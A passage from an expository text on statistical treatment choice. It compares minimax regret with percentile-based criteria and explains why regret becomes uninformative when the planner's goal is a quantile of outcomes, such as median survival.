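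The logit rule survives this test, although under Wald's definition following the sign beats it at every effect except zero. Giving each treatment to half the population whatever the trial shows also survives. That planner always loses half the effect, while one who follows the sign loses either nothing or all of it, so neither loss distribution dominates the other. The test can't rule out ignoring the data because it takes no position on risk. To rule that out, a planner has to decide how much a rare large loss matters, and using the mean is one way to do so.

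A cautious planner might instead judge a rule by the 10th percentile of its welfare, the level it reaches in at least nine samples out of ten. For an all-or-nothing rule, the shortfall at this percentile is zero if the chance of a mistake is below 10 per cent, and the full effect otherwise. With 145 patients per treatment, a planner who picks the treatment with the better sample average errs at least 10 per cent of the time for effects up to 1.28 standard errors. The largest shortfall is then 0.075, compared with 0.17 for a 5 per cent significance test. Moving the cut-off for the estimated effect above or below zero increases the largest shortfall, and this holds for every percentile below the median. A planner who must treat everyone alike and worries about bad samples should therefore still follow the averages.

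Using percentiles can also make maximin less extreme. Suppose treatment a cures 60 per cent of patients, and the planner tests b on ten people and adopts it only if all ten recover. The planner will then adopt a worse treatment at most about 6 times in a thousand. The 10th percentile of welfare is therefore never below 0.6, which is also the welfare from never adopting b, so maximin no longer requires the planner to ignore the trial.

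A percentile ignores everything beyond it. Suppose the planner is sure that the cure rates differ by at least 0.1. With 145 patients per treatment, the chance of a mistake is then at most about 4 per cent, so the largest shortfall at the 10th percentile is zero, as if the trial were perfect. Each mistake still means at least ten fewer recoveries per hundred people, which ordinary regret counts. Percentiles above the median are even worse, because a planner who tosses a coin picks the better treatment half the time and so has no shortfall there. Like ordinary regret, these criteria depend on samples that never occurred, so Berger's objection applies to them too.

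### When the goal is a quantile of outcomes

So far the planner has wanted the highest mean outcome, but some planners care more about the typical person or the worst-off. A cancer specialist may want to raise median survival, and a school system may want to raise the results of its weakest pupils. Guggenberger and colleagues make a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, the goal and look for the minimax-regret rule. They find that if outcomes can be anything between 0 and 1, and the trial either has a fixed number of patients on each treatment or assigns them at random, every rule has a maximum regret of 1, the largest possible, however many patients take part. Every rule is therefore optimal by this criterion, including ignoring the data or giving everyone the treatment that did worse in the trial.

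The reason is that a quantile can jump. Suppose the goal is to maximize the median outcome, where recovery counts as 1 and failure as 0, so the median is 1 if more than half of patients recover and 0 if fewer do. Say treatment a cures 50.01 per cent of patients and treatment b cures nobody. In a trial, ten patients receive each treatment. The planner then gives everyone the treatment with the higher recovery rate in the trial, tossing a coin for ties. Everyone gets b only if all ten patients on a fail and the coin favours b, which happens about once in 2,000 trials. Over all possible trials, a future patient's chance of recovery is therefore 49.99 per cent, compared with 50.01 per cent if everyone always got a. The median outcome drops from 1 to 0, so regret is 1. If the goal were the mean, regret would be 0.0002.

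Every rule has this problem. If the planner ever gives a to some people after a trial in which nobody on a recovers, the problem arises when a cures nobody and b cures just over half. A few future patients then receive a useless treatment, which lowers the recovery rate below one half. If the planner always gives b after such a trial, the problem arises when b cures nobody and a cures just over half. Sometimes, by chance, nobody on a will recover in the trial, and the planner will then give b to everyone. In both cases, the good treatment's cure rate can be close enough to one half for the rare mistake to change the median. The same argument works for other quantiles with a different threshold, and the result also holds when the planner observes a covariate.

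With means, minimax regret gives useful advice because mistakes that cause larger losses are also less likely. With a quantile, this relationship need not hold. Requiring outcomes to vary continuously does not restore it, because a continuous distribution can change almost as abruptly as one with a jump. A planner would have to limit how steep the change can be near the chosen quantile. This is an extra assumption about the state space, like the limit on variance needed when outcomes are unbounded.

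Part of the result comes from the order of the calculation. Guggenberger and colleagues pool the randomness of the trial, of the assignment and of the patient's own response before taking the quantile. They think this is natural when somebody chooses for one person, such as a traveller who picks one of two hotels from a few ratings and stays there once. A health service could instead find the median outcome under each treatment and average the loss over samples. The regret of an all-or-nothing rule is then the chance of a mistake times the gap between the medians, so the rare mistake in the example above adds almost nothing to regret. But if the cure rates are 50.01 and 49.99 per cent, the medians still differ by 1, and no trial of ordinary size can show which treatment is better. Any such rule errs at least about half the time either with these rates or with the rates swapped, so its maximum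 regret is at least about one half, which a coin toss achieves without data.

These results depend on very particular worst states, and in most others the data help. Guggenberger and colleagues simulated trials of thirty patients on an innovation, with 18,564 possible distributions of its outcomes and a known quantile for untreated people. In all but one comparison where untreated outcomes varied smoothly, following the sample quantile did at least as well under most of these distributions as a rule that ignores the data, though often by a tiny margin. Because minimax regret cannot distinguish between the rules in an ordinary two-treatment trial, they suggest using one that is optimal for the mean.

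That advice is risky if the mean and the quantile favour different treatments. Suppose everyone on treatment a lives for 12 months, while on treatment b 40 per cent of patients live for 36 months and the rest for six. Mean survival on b is 18 months, but median survival is six. A defender of expected regret would change the welfare measure instead of the criterion. A planner who worries about early deaths can count the share of patients who live for at least a year, which is 100 per cent on a and 40 per cent on b. This share is a mean of yes-or-no outcomes, so all the results for recoveries apply to it and the trial is useful again. The planner has to choose the cutoff in advance, however, and a two-year cutoff would favour b.
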